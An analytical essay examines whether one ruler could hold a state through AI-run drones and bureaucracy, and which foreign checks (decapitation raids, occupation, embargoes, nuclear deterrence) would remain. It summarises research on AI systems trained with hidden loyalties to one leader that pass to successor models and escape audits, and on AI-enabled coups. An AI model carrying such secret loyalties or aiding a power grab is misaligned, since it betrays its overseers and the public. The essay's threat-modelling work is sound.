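# Outside and rival checks on a state ruled through automated force

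## What is the argument that one person could rule a state by machines, and what does it leave out?

Political scientists classify dictatorships by who holds power, such as a ruling party, an army or a royal house. In a personalist regime, one person controls policy and appointments instead. Even that person does not govern alone. He relies on enforcers, meaning whoever carries out his coercion, and until now these have been soldiers, police and prison guards. He also needs officials to collect taxes and pass on his orders, and workers whose output pays for everything else. Any of these people can refuse, and rulers have fallen when enough of them did.

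Some writers think technology is reducing the number of people a ruler needs to hold power. A 2020 commentary from CNAS, a Washington think tank, argued that software lets regimes watch their opponents with far fewer resources than older secret police needed, because it can read text messages without paid staff. A newer claim goes well beyond surveillance to automated force, meaning drones, robots, weapons and surveillance systems that act on orders without human soldiers or police. Its proponents say that with enough of these systems, a ruler could hold a state by force with almost no people. This minimal-staff argument depends on AI much better than today's most capable systems, known as frontier AI.

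### Why rulers have needed so many people

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and a co-author discussed the dictator's staffing problem in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026, and the co-author discussed it again in a post, *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* A ruler's censors, police and intelligence analysts may shirk, steal, lie, leak or plot. The able ones are the most dangerous, because the general who wins wars is also best placed to stage a coup. So dictators tend to promote loyal but mediocre people and accept a badly run state. Scholars of autocracy call this the loyalty-competence trade-off.

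Refusal doesn't have to be dramatic. According to the post, the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguard, didn't need to kill Nero; it abandoned him for a rival. Marina Ovsyannikova ran onto a Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Enforcers can also end up with more power than the people they serve. In the judgement of the *Journal of Democracy* (2026), the US-Israeli war in Iran turned the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps from the regime's chief tool of coercion into the regime itself.

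Rulers know all this, which is a reason to expect them to want machines. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) treats Xi Jinping's purges of Chinese commanders and the Chinese army's turn to AI as a single problem, arguing that he distrusts the officers and hopes the machines will make up for them. Its evidence is tens of thousands of articles in the army's own newspaper, which can help show what the leadership hopes for but little about what the machines can do.

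### The minimal-staff argument

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out the argument in detail. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper starts from a ruler's dependence on other people, which spreads power through a society even against his wishes. It then supposes AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, including weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence, and that can also control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. A ruler with such AI would not need people in his chain of command. He has to earn and keep the loyalty of human subordinates, but he could have an AI system trained to be loyal to him from the start.

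The three researchers name three things that would raise the risk of a coup.

One route is an AI workforce openly loyal to a single leader. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to demand that military robots obey him. If designers train the robots to follow both the law and the commander without settling which comes first, the robots may carry out an illegal order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect that a war scare would shorten debate over such details.

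Another is secret loyalty. A chief executive who has replaced most of his company's engineers with AI systems that obey him could tell them to build the next generation with a hidden loyalty to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and an army might eventually buy a system descended from them. Testers may find nothing wrong, particularly if the company understands its models far better than the auditors do. The Forethought researchers add that this would take a lot of technical work today, and that current systems can learn only basic deception that is easy to discover.

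The last is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. A few people with sole use of the best AI could design weapons in secret and have robots build them, even if the army had automated nothing beforehand. If the army already runs on autonomous systems, the same people could hack those instead. Rising costs, faster progress once AI does AI research, and a government merging all development into one project could each reduce the number of people with such access.

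Forethought estimates that if AI systems match the human brain in efficiency by 2030, a company could run one to ten billion copies, equal to five to fifty billion workers once their longer hours are counted. The evidence on robots is weaker. Forethought cites a rough figure of $18 an hour to operate a humanoid robot, perhaps falling below $1 with mass production, but grants that robots able to match people at all tasks still need significant technical progress. A robot that can't do work such as clearing a building could not replace a police officer, even if it cost little to run.

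The argument also covers both seizing power and keeping it, which need different amounts of machinery. Seizing power can take very little. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and some succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army stood aside. Holding a country for years means guarding roads, ports and prisons every day, which a few battalions cannot do, whether human or automated. The argument therefore relies on fuller automation to explain how a ruler could keep power. Machines would take over the work of strikers and protesters, and then the work of the ruler's own supporters, until no human was in a position to loosen his grip on power. The argument discusses how someone might take power at much greater length than how he would keep it.

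### How far this is from present practice

The researchers describe these capabilities as "far beyond those we see today". The systems' loyalty, whether open or secret, also matters only once armies and ministries are using them.

So far, AI has mostly improved dictatorships' surveillance, giving autocrats powers that none had before. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), by Jie (Jason) Lian, a research fellow at Harvard, describes the gap between seeing a protester and stopping one. For coercion, regimes still rely on human henchmen, who can shirk, defect or disobey. Lian expects the costs to autocrats to rise.

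Iran is the clearest recent case. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) recount in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that the government installed AI-driven street cameras after the 2022 protests to catch women who broke the hijab rules, but women kept breaking them. In January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces, and the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, in a crackdown that may have killed more than thirty thousand people. Men did the shooting, and if enough of them had refused, the cameras could not have kept the regime in power.

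Anastasopoulos and Lian go further and argue that better AI will never let a regime predict dissent reliably. Suppose a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and is right 99 per cent of the time. It catches nearly all ten but also flags about ten thousand innocent people. The police must then ignore the alerts or harass thousands of innocent people, and people who see compliance go unrewarded grow angrier. The arithmetic is correct, but Anastasopoulos and Lian are too quick to conclude that no amount of computing power can solve the problem. The error rate may fall even though dissidents will stay rare. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 would raise only about ten false alarms in the same million. Their other reasons are stronger. Citizens change their habits once they know what the system looks for, and local officials falsify data to please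 their superiors.

Even if surveillance keeps producing false alarms, they hurt a ruler mainly by provoking people, and Iran's rulers outlasted enormous provocation because their gunmen obeyed. The minimal-staff argument concerns a ruler whose gunmen always obey, so the real limits of surveillance do not refute it.

A ruler might also keep his staff and watch them more closely. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), a companion piece to Lian's in the *Journal of Democracy*, warns that autocrats with AI will root out officials who deliberately delay orders, refuse them or leak, unless democracies build new legal protections for them. According to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, an early Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, but local governments began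 to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it watched.

Plans to replace state workers outright with AI go further than anything now in operation. Russia's digital development minister has said AI could replace half the country's officials or slightly more, and in 2026 the Emirati prime minister promised to hand half of the federal government's work to autonomous AI agents within two years. Both statements concern office work, not riot police.

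Schneier's co-author doubts that replacing staff with machines would free a ruler from depending on people, even if it went ahead. Engineers would still have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and their work is too technical for him to check. The engineers could delay an alert by a few hours on the day a rival marches on the capital. Schneier and his co-author call them digital praetorians and argue that the ruler has swapped a large untrustworthy staff for a small one that he understands less. Russia has behaved as if this were true. When IT workers began leaving in 2022, the Kremlin offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages.

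The disagreement with Forethought here is about whether AI will be able to maintain and improve itself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar assume that it will, in which case a ruler would no longer need engineers, just as he would no longer need soldiers. Schneier's co-author assumes that it will not for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects it soon. The record of 2026 doesn't settle the question, though it does show that no present regime runs on machines alone.

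### A theory of checks inside the state

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI companies train their models to refuse to help with a coup, and let outsiders audit those models for hidden loyalties. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person commands enough of it to take over. They also want legislatures, courts, company boards and employees to see what the strongest systems can do. Nearly all of these checks operate within one country, and nearly all have to work before the coup.

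In the argument, foreign states appear as rivals whose weapons push an army into hasty automation, as spies who might plant secret loyalties of their own, and as possible partners. The Forethought researchers want allied countries to receive information about AI projects and to help oversee any single national project. They also suggest spreading AI development and the supply of computing chips across several countries, which would leave outsiders with something to withhold. But they do not work through what foreign states could do about a ruler who had already taken power.

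Forethought does have a reason to think the outside world might not matter. Very fast AI progress could give one country extreme dominance over all the others, so a coup in the leading AI country, which in 2025 Forethought took to be the United States and possibly China later, could leave its leaders in effective control of the rest of the world. No foreign check would then remain. But this argument covers only one or two countries, and only if the leader's advantage is enormous. It doesn't apply to a would-be sole ruler of a middling state who buys his drones abroad. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, shares most of Forethought's worries but is more cautious here. It says there might be "a long path" between seizing one institution and making all the important decisions about the future, since no institution today makes all of them, not even the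 most powerful government.

Take the ruler's own soldiers, officials and workers away, as the minimal-staff argument does, and several possible checks remain:

- Foreign force. Another state could invade, bomb the ruler's bases or try to kill him.
- Sanctions. Other governments could cut his trade and freeze his money.
- Embargoes on chips, computing power and spare parts, without which machines eventually stop.
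- Armed citizens, perhaps with drones and AI of their own.
- Rivals at home who hold advanced AI that he does not control.

Foreign force, sanctions and embargoes are external checks, which come from outside the ruler's state and can remove, weaken or restrain him. Armed citizens and domestic rivals live within his borders but outside his chain of command. Forethought's case for sharing AI widely already relies on such rivals, who could keep each other in check.

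### Means, motive and a point of dependence

A check on a ruler works only if somebody has both the means and the motive to act, and the ruler relies on something he cannot replace. That might be a bank account abroad, a factory that makes batteries, or his own life.

A general strike shows how the minimal-staff argument affects this list. Strikers have the means, since they can stay at home, and they may have plenty of motive. A ruler who needs their labour has to bargain with them or use force. If machines do the work, the strikers' means and motive are unchanged, but the strike achieves nothing. The argument is therefore that AI removes the ruler's dependence on their own people. It leaves open whether AI removes other kinds of dependence, and AI could easily add new ones.

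If a ruler dismissed most of his police and ran his surveillance and patrol drones on frontier AI rented from an American company, could the US government stop him by cutting off the service?

The US government has the means to cut off foreign access to advanced AI models. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* recounts that in June 2026 a US Commerce Department export-control order barred all foreign nationals from the two most advanced models of Anthropic, an American AI developer. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

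Washington's motive is much more doubtful. The order applied to all foreigners, so it is not evidence that Washington would cut off one friendly ruler over how he treats his subjects. He is a paying customer and may be an ally. Washington could as easily be his patron, supplying him with money, arms, technology or troops.

The ruler's earlier choices determine how much he depends on his foreign patron. If his drones consult the rented model for every decision, they stop when it does. If he has kept a good enough open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, on chips he owns, he loses some quality and carries on. The June order was public, so a careful ruler would have seen the need for such a backup. He may still prefer to rent, because foreign guards have no local base and no cousins in a rival faction. Byzantine emperors hired the Varangians for this reason. Renting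 makes a palace coup less likely, but it gives the patron leverage over him, which grows with every policeman he dismisses.

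## Could a foreign military remove a ruler whose forces are automated?

A foreign army can end one man's rule more directly than any other outside check because it can kill or capture him. Military writers call this decapitation. American forces took part in two such attacks in early 2026, against Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela and Ali Khamenei of Iran. Neither man ruled through automated force, and neither had nuclear weapons, which might have deterred the attackers. The attackers reached each man on the first day, but both men's governments were still in power in early December.

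### Venezuela

In the early hours of 3 January, more than 200 American special operations troops flew into Caracas and seized Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores. About 150 aircraft took part, according to *A Guide to Maduro's Capture and Venezuela's Uncertain Future*, a briefing by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. No Americans died, but early estimates were that about 75 people on the ground did, including 32 Cubans who served as Maduro's bodyguards.

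Satellite pictures show how little the Americans hit in Venezuela. *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe*, a site-by-site review of the damage by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that they destroyed enough missile batteries and radars to open a corridor for their helicopters and left many others alone. They also jammed the Venezuelan command network, which reacted too late. At Fort Tiuna, the military complex where Maduro had bunkers, they wrecked the depot of an armoured unit that could have overrun the lightly armed raiders, but spared the barracks and headquarters around it. They bombed a pier at the port of La Guaira but didn't touch the navy ships there. The CSIS analysts think Washington may already have decided to work through the existing government and wanted an intact army to keep order.

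Venezuela's supreme court ordered the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over. She did so on 5 January, the day Maduro pleaded not guilty in a New York court. Elliott Abrams, a former US envoy for Venezuela, predicted in the CFR briefing that the regime would keep running the country.

So far he has been right. On 3 December Venezuela still had no date for a presidential election, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026), although the country's rules call for a vote within thirty days of a president's removal. The US State Department wants Venezuela to renew its supreme court by the end of the year and its electoral authority soon afterwards. Only then would Rodríguez declare the presidency vacant, which would open a six-month window for calling a vote. Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026) reports, however,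 that she puts economic stabilisation and recovery before any transition and has called that order non-negotiable. Perfil's *Encuesta en Venezuela* reports an AtlasIntel and Bloomberg poll in which 20.4 per cent approved of her government, down from 37 per cent in February. Her personal ratings were about as bad as Maduro's.

The United States did gain a good deal from the raid. In January its energy secretary announced that it would oversee sales of Venezuelan oil indefinitely, and the two governments later reached an oil agreement. The opposition leader María Corina Machado came home in October after ten months in exile. Trump had warned Rodríguez that she would fare worse than Maduro if she didn't do what was right, and the raid made the threat credible. The United States now has a hold over Venezuela's government without having to run the country, but Venezuelans are still waiting to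 choose their rulers.

### Iran

The attack on Iran was far larger. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February, and an Israeli strike killed Khamenei in his compound. Strikes that day and over the following weeks killed around fifty senior officials, including the defence minister and the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Counts of Iranian deaths range from about 3,400 to more than 7,600.

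According to Frank (2026), *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23*, the Pentagon had counted 23 American dead, 11 of them from enemy fire, and 865 wounded by the end of October. The deadliest attack came on the second day, when an Iranian drone killed six army reservists in Kuwait. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June, but the truce collapsed in July after Iranian attacks on merchant ships, according to El Cronista's *23 US troops dead, 865 wounded*. More than half of the wounded were hurt after the truce collapsed. By December the war had shrunk to an American naval blockade, Iranian threats to shipping and occasional strikes. Trump said on 1 December that he no longer wanted an agreement and wasn't seeking regime change, though a new leadership would be "fine", according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*.

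The Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, picked Khamenei's son Mojtaba on 8 March. He has issued written messages, including one on 26 November, but has not appeared in public, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*. In practice, six men make the biggest decisions together. Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* lists them as the president, the foreign minister and four men from the armed forces or the Guards. In the same article, Sanam Vakil of Chatham House, a London think tank, says Iran now has "no clear, final arbiter".

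Iran's new leadership is more military than the old one and in some ways harsher. It has kept the Strait of Hormuz closed for months, a step the elder Khamenei had avoided, and the head of its internal security militia has overseen nearly 700 executions this year. It is also less clerical. Some Tehran restaurants now serve French wine, and women ignore the veil more openly. Vatanka (2026), in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran’s regime*, reported in March that American intelligence expected the regime to survive, weaker and more hardline, with the Guards in greater control, and that forecast has held up.

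Bombing killed Iran's leader without first defeating his army, but it could not determine who followed him. It may also have made the surviving leaders more stubborn. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, a legal and military analysis of the campaign up to early August, argues that killing Khamenei on the opening night used up the attackers' greatest leverage before any bargaining began. The remaining leaders concluded that the regime's survival was at stake, which helps explain why they put up with so much damage. No ground force was ready to exploit the early confusion, and the regime had time to recover.

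### What the wider record shows

Two cases prove little, but *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, covers 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed the target. It compares these killings with serious attempts that failed. Whether a bullet hits or narrowly misses is mostly luck, so the two groups of countries should otherwise be alike, and a later difference between them probably comes from the leader's death. Countries whose autocrat was killed were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy than countries whose autocrat survived.

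The effect is real, though most autocracies did not become democracies after an assassination. Comparing successful and failed attempts also can't distinguish killings that opened a regime from failed attempts that provoked a crackdown, since either would widen the gap between the two groups.

A ruler's natural death changes less than removal by force. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in about nine cases out of ten. People who owe their jobs and safety to a regime have strong reasons to agree on a successor quickly. But a dictator who stays in power until he dies has probably built a sturdier regime than most, so the figure may overstate how well an average dictatorship would cope.

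Foreign invaders have a poor record of replacing rulers with something better. *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), by Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten, examines 70 regime changes that foreign states imposed in the twentieth century. Sponsoring elections was not enough to produce democracy. Success depended largely on whether the country was fairly rich, had a homogeneous society and had governed itself through representatives before.

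Venezuela and Iran look typical of this record, but every regime in these studies had insiders who could take over. Venezuela had a vice-president, a court to install her and an army to back her. Iran had an assembly of clerics and a Revolutionary Guard Corps with its own money and commanders. We can therefore learn little from the averages about a state whose ruler has removed such people, which AI will make possible according to the minimal-staff argument.

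### A ruler with no successor

U.S. Air Force doctrine, as Just Security quotes it, holds that attacks on leaders work best against a single authoritarian figure "who cannot be easily replaced". Khamenei had ruled for more than three decades and still proved replaceable. A sole ruler served by machines would fit that description much better, because in freeing himself from disloyal generals and ministers he would have made himself the only part of his state that could not be replaced.

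The ruler could name an heir, but heirs are dangerous to dictators. An heir needs the passwords to take over when the ruler dies, but if he already has them he can use them early. In an ordinary dictatorship, an ambitious heir needs a faction behind him, and the ruler may notice him building it, whereas in an automated state he would need only the means of giving orders.

Hiding is another defence, and automation makes it easier. The Americans found Maduro after long surveillance of his habits, including by sources on the ground. A ruler with few human staff has fewer people who could betray him and no cabinet to meet. Mojtaba Khamenei has stayed out of sight for nine months, and foreigners can't be sure how much he decides. A sole ruler could hide like this for years, but he would still have to send orders. An enemy might trace the signals, and one who could forge them would not need to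 find him.

If a foreign state did kill or capture him, the outcome would depend on how he had set up his machines.

The ruler might have built his machines to need his approval at regular intervals and to stop without it. If he feared his own engineers, he would have reason to do this, since nobody could take control of the machines by killing him. It would also make him very vulnerable to a foreign attack, because one successful raid would end his rule. The attacker would then face a country with no working police and, if the ruler had automated his ministries too, nobody to collect taxes or run the ports. Washington apparently spared Venezuela's army so that someone could keep order, but here no force would be left to do so. Neighbouring states might fear this collapse more than they feared the ruler, since nearly eight million people have left Venezuela since 2014 even though its government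 kept functioning.

If a ruler's machines obey whoever holds the controls, removing him would produce something closer to a palace coup. The controls might be a set of credentials, a command centre, or an administrator's account at the firm that maintains the software. The ruler's remaining engineers, his relatives and the foreign attacker would all race to get hold of them. If an engineer won, the country would have a new dictator within hours. If the attacker won, it would gain a working security force that would not resist the change. Rodríguez had to keep the defence and interior ministers on her side, and Washington had to keep her in line, but a foreign power with the controls would not have to bargain with anyone. Life might change little for the people living under the machines.

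A ruler who feared foreign attack more than his own staff could leave orders for his automated forces to follow after his death. The closest example today is Iran, whose devolved chain of command would keep missiles flying even if senior commanders died, according to the Hindustan Times. But Iran's officers can still recognise that a war is over, or decide not to fire. Machines might keep following old orders after the reasons for them had gone, especially in a situation the ruler hadn't foreseen.

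The ruler's orders could be as simple as a list of targets for retaliation. With much better AI, he might instead order the system to keep governing as he would have. A system as capable as the ones Forethought imagines might control a country indefinitely. Killing the ruler would then achieve almost nothing, and no one would be left with the authority to change the orders.

Standing orders deter an attack only if foreign governments believe they exist. A ruler would therefore want to claim he had left such orders, whether or not he had. Actually leaving them would be risky for him, since a broken communications link or a false report of his death could set them off while he was alive. An attacker is unlikely to know in advance whether the orders exist, so he would have to plan to defeat the machines as well as remove the ruler.

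### Defenders that don't give up

People stop fighting because they are afraid, think about their families, or wonder who will pay them next month, and none of these reasons applies to a machine. Venezuela's armed forces were corrupt and had low morale, and CSIS suggests the Americans may have spared them partly to signal that their quarrel was with Maduro. An officer can respond to such a signal by staying in his barracks. An automated missile battery would keep firing at any target its sensors found and its instructions covered, even after the ruler's cause was lost, unless someone had programmed it to surrender.

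Armies usually collapse long before the enemy has destroyed them, but drones could keep fighting until none were left. In an invented example, a ruler has 20,000 armed drones and builds 1,000 more each month, while an attacker destroys 3,000 a month, so the stock shrinks by 2,000. A human force that gave up after losing a fifth of its strength would last two months at that rate, while the drones would last ten. If the ruler could build 3,000 a month, the stock would not shrink until the attacker hit the factories.

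An automated force that always obeys its ruler can still be bombed. The Americans destroyed Venezuelan missile launchers because their crews had left them in the open without camouflage, and launchers with no crew would have been just as vulnerable if equally exposed. Automated launchers could move, hide and react faster than those crews did, but they would still need fuel, ammunition and radars, which give away their position when they transmit.

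Jamming is a harder problem for the defender. Venezuela's command network failed under electronic attack, and machines that depended on orders from a central computer would fail in the same way. A ruler can give each machine enough software to act without a link, but he can't correct a machine he has no link to, and an enemy can try to fool it with decoys. An enemy may also hack the machines. Human soldiers defect one at a time or one unit at a time, but thousands of drones running the same software share the same flaws, so a single successful attack might turn or disable all of them. A ruler could reduce that danger by buying several different systems, but he would then need more people who understood them.

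The attacker could also win by making weapons faster than the ruler can replace his losses. Past wars suggest this takes time. German arms production rose through 1944 despite Allied bombing. After raids on Schweinfurt, where factories made most of the country's ball bearings, the Germans drew on stockpiles, bought abroad and redesigned machinery to use fewer bearings. Iran has kept up its threat to shipping with mines, small boats and missiles that are cheap, easy to scatter and fairly quick to replace. After five months of air supremacy, the Americans were worrying about their own stocks of munitions and interceptors. A rich country would probably outproduce an isolated ruler, but it would have to stay willing to fight long enough to win.

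A foreign military could coerce the ruler instead of destroying his whole force. Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996), which Just Security draws on, examined more than 30 air campaigns and found that bombing coerced governments best when it convinced them that their military plans could not succeed. Punishing them or killing their leaders worked less well. A sole ruler can be convinced too. He may be easier to bargain with than a junta, because no faction could overrule him and no general could refuse his order to stop, so his whole force could lay down its arms at once.

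Killing him would lose that chance. American doctrine already gives a similar reason for often sparing enemy leaders, which is that someone has to be left to make peace. Human subordinates can usually do that, but if the machines in a one-person state were acting on a dead man's orders, there might be no one who could agree to a ceasefire or make them observe it. Capturing him alive, as the Americans captured Maduro, would be much more useful, provided he could be persuaded to order a ceasefire and the machines would accept the order from a prisoner. A cautious ruler might have instructed them in advance to ignore any orders he gave in captivity.

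### Holding the country afterwards

Aircraft cannot police a city or inspect a bunker. The countries that attacked Iran still don't know where much of its enriched uranium is. Replacing a regime takes many people on the ground. The counterinsurgency manual that the US Army and Marine Corps issued in 2006 gave 20 counterinsurgents per 1,000 residents as a common minimum. That would mean 560,000 for Venezuela, with roughly 28 million people, and 1.8 million for Iran, with about 90 million, which is more than all the active-duty members of the American armed forces. Any such ratio is crude, and local police can supply part of the number, but it helps explain why Washington settled for Rodríguez and why no army marched on Tehran.

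An automated state would be harder to occupy because there would be no old police to rehire, but easier because disbanding its forces wouldn't create a mass of angry former soldiers. After the American authorities in Iraq dissolved its army in 2003, many of the men they had put out of work joined the insurgency. Insurgents in an automated state might still find the switched-off drones and turn them on again.

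An invader could use machines too. In the assault, they would take the losses that now discourage governments from attacking. In the occupation, they could watch roads and guard depots, and if they became good enough, the minimal-staff argument would apply to a foreign occupier as it does to a domestic dictator. Today's robots are not good enough, so an occupier would still need many soldiers and police.

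A government that invaded with only robots would avoid losing soldiers, but it would still face other problems, such as higher oil prices. The war in Iran has killed 23 Americans, a small number for a war of its size, but it has also disrupted shipping, raised fears for energy supplies and depleted stocks of weapons. The Hindustan Times expects Trump to have less freedom to resume the war once Democrats take control of Congress in January.

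Whether a foreign government uses force against a ruler also depends on what it wants. Brad Setser, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks access for American oil companies was foremost in Trump's mind in Venezuela. American war aims in Iran shifted from missiles and nuclear work towards reopening a strait that had been open when the war began. How either ruler treated his own people was at most one motive among several. A sole ruler who sold oil on good terms and threatened nobody abroad might give foreign governments no reason to intervene. He might also have a stronger foreign protector than Maduro had in Cuba.

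Better automated forces would make invasion more tempting, including to some governments with no interest in freeing the population. Washington left Maduro's deputies, including Delcy Rodríguez, in place partly because governing Venezuela directly would have taken an enormous army. A power that could govern it with a few thousand technicians would have much less need for those deputies and less reason to leave.

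## Would nuclear weapons protect such a ruler from outside force?

Neither Venezuela nor Iran could respond to the attacks of 2026 by destroying an American city. A ruler with nuclear weapons could threaten to do so, provided some of them survived the first attack. Strategists call the ability to retaliate with surviving nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. Nuclear weapons can also deter a conventional invasion or a raid on the ruler's bunker.

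### Why a small arsenal can be enough

A weaker state can deter a stronger one without being able to win a war, provided the stronger state's likely losses would exceed its possible gains. In an invented example, a ruler has 60 warheads, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one before launch. On average three would survive, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. Even if the attacker's chance per warhead rose to 99 per cent, the chance of a survivor would be about 45 per cent. Few governments would run that risk to remove a dictator who had not attacked them. The calculation assumes that each warhead survives or is destroyed independently of the others, so it fails if one blow could disable them all, for example by cutting the only line on which the ruler can give orders.

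Foreign governments also have to believe that he would fire. They have good reason to if he is about to die anyway, but much less if he threatens nuclear war to win a trade concession, since he would be inviting his own destruction for a small prize. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested threats of the second kind in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They examined more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state used military threats to make another change its behaviour, and found that nuclear states succeeded no more often than others. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing whatever is in dispute, and using them would do the user serious harm. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons may still deter.

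Deterrence is harder to measure, because nobody can count the attacks that governments considered and dropped. No foreign army has removed the ruler of a nuclear-armed state, but only ten states have built nuclear weapons, and most also had strong armies or powerful allies. Nuclear-armed states still face smaller attacks. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, when Israel probably already had a bomb, and Ukraine seized part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. A sole ruler could reasonably hope that nuclear weapons would keep foreign troops out of his capital, but not that they would prevent every attack on his territory.

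### North Korea and Libya

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and its sixth, the most recent, in 2017. Outsiders disagree about how many warheads it now has. South Korea's defence minister estimated in August that it had up to 120, while the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, puts the figure at around 60, according to Anews' *North Korea's Kim calls for further expansion of nuclear programme* (2026). *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) gives a range of 60 to 100 and estimates that the country can make enough material for 7 to 18 more each year. The number affects North Korea's ability to retaliate after a first strike. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each warhead, doubling the arsenal from 60 to 120 raises the chance that at least one survives from 45 to 70 per cent.

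In December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed with the United States and Britain to give up his nuclear programme, and Washington lifted most of its sanctions. In 2011 Libyans rose against him, NATO aircraft bombed his forces, and rebels killed him that October. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, pointed out that two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes, Gaddafi and evidently Saddam Hussein, had lost their regimes and their lives within a decade. It worried that authoritarian leaders would have a personal interest in keeping their nuclear ambitions. North Korea's foreign ministry drew that lesson during the bombing, calling Libya's disarmament a trick to make the country easier to invade.

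The contrast between Libya and North Korea is less clear than Pyongyang presents it. Gaddafi had no nuclear weapon to give up in 2003, only equipment, much of it still in crates, and the American invasion of Iraq that year had shown him that a suspected weapons programme could provoke an attack. North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China, and nobody invaded it in the half-century between the Korean War and its first nuclear test. The bomb added to protection that the Kim family already had.

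Iran may be the more useful warning for a ruler who has not started a nuclear programme. It had a programme but no weapon when the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, eight months before the war that killed Khamenei. Trump named preventing an Iranian bomb as one reason for that war. An unfinished programme gives enemies a reason to attack before the ruler has a weapon to deter them.

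### What Pyongyang has said since the attacks

North Korea fired a salvo of what it called hypersonic missiles about seven hours after Trump announced Maduro's removal. Kim said that "complicated international events" showed the need for a stronger nuclear deterrent, and analysts took him to mean Venezuela, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korean leader seems to reference Venezuela* (2026). In March, after the strikes on Iran, he told his parliament, without naming Iran, that "the present situation clearly proves" that North Korea had been right to refuse American pressure and "sweet talk", as Ada Derana's *Kim Jong Un says Iran war justifies North Koreas decision* (2026) reports. He is willing to meet Trump again only if Washington accepts North Korea as a nuclear power.

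PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that Kim visited nuclear facilities in late November, days after he ignored an offer from Trump to meet. He called the country's nuclear status "absolutely inviolable" and said he would treat any attempt to deny it as a declaration of war. *North Korea's Kim urges wider tactical nuclear weapons deployment on facility tour* (2026) reports that state media also showed equipment that analysts think belongs to a naval reactor programme. Reactors would let submarines stay hidden at sea for long periods, which would make a retaliatory strike much harder to prevent.

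A ruler whose country has endured decades of hardship to get these weapons will naturally claim that events have proved him right. DW's *N. Korea threatens nuclear strikes if 'provoked'* (2022) reports that Kim had already called the country's nuclear status "irreversible" in 2022, so the attacks of 2026 did not change his mind. But they strengthened his argument for having the bomb, which could also persuade rulers without one.

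### Can a one-man regime build the bomb?

A sole ruler who took over a nuclear-armed state would inherit its arsenal. In any other state, the ruler would have to build one, and dictators of this type are more eager than other rulers to try but less likely to succeed.

*Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014) found that personalist dictatorships were especially likely to seek nuclear weapons. Earlier studies had found that regime type hardly mattered, but they compared democracies with dictatorships without separating the dictatorships by kind. Personalist leaders see the bomb as an answer to worries about their own survival, and fewer people can stop them from seeking it. Weeks added in an interview with On Wisconsin, a university magazine, that other countries often impose heavy penalties on states that seek nuclear weapons, and that strongmen don't feel those penalties the way leaders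 who answer to a party or a junta would.

Building the weapons takes patient, honest technical work, which the same leaders tend to undermine. Jacques Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that rulers who interfere with their scientists destroy the professional commitment that difficult projects need. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* reaches a related conclusion from Iraq and Libya, where one man's dominance weakened state institutions. Her book *Unclear Physics* (2016) shows that Saddam's scientists could hide delays because he had few independent ways to check on them, and that Gaddafi had dismantled so much of the state that he lacked people able to run a large project.

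North Korea, as personal a dictatorship as any, did build nuclear weapons, though it took decades and had foreign help. The record supports the claim that such regimes build them slowly and wastefully better than the claim that they can't build them at all.

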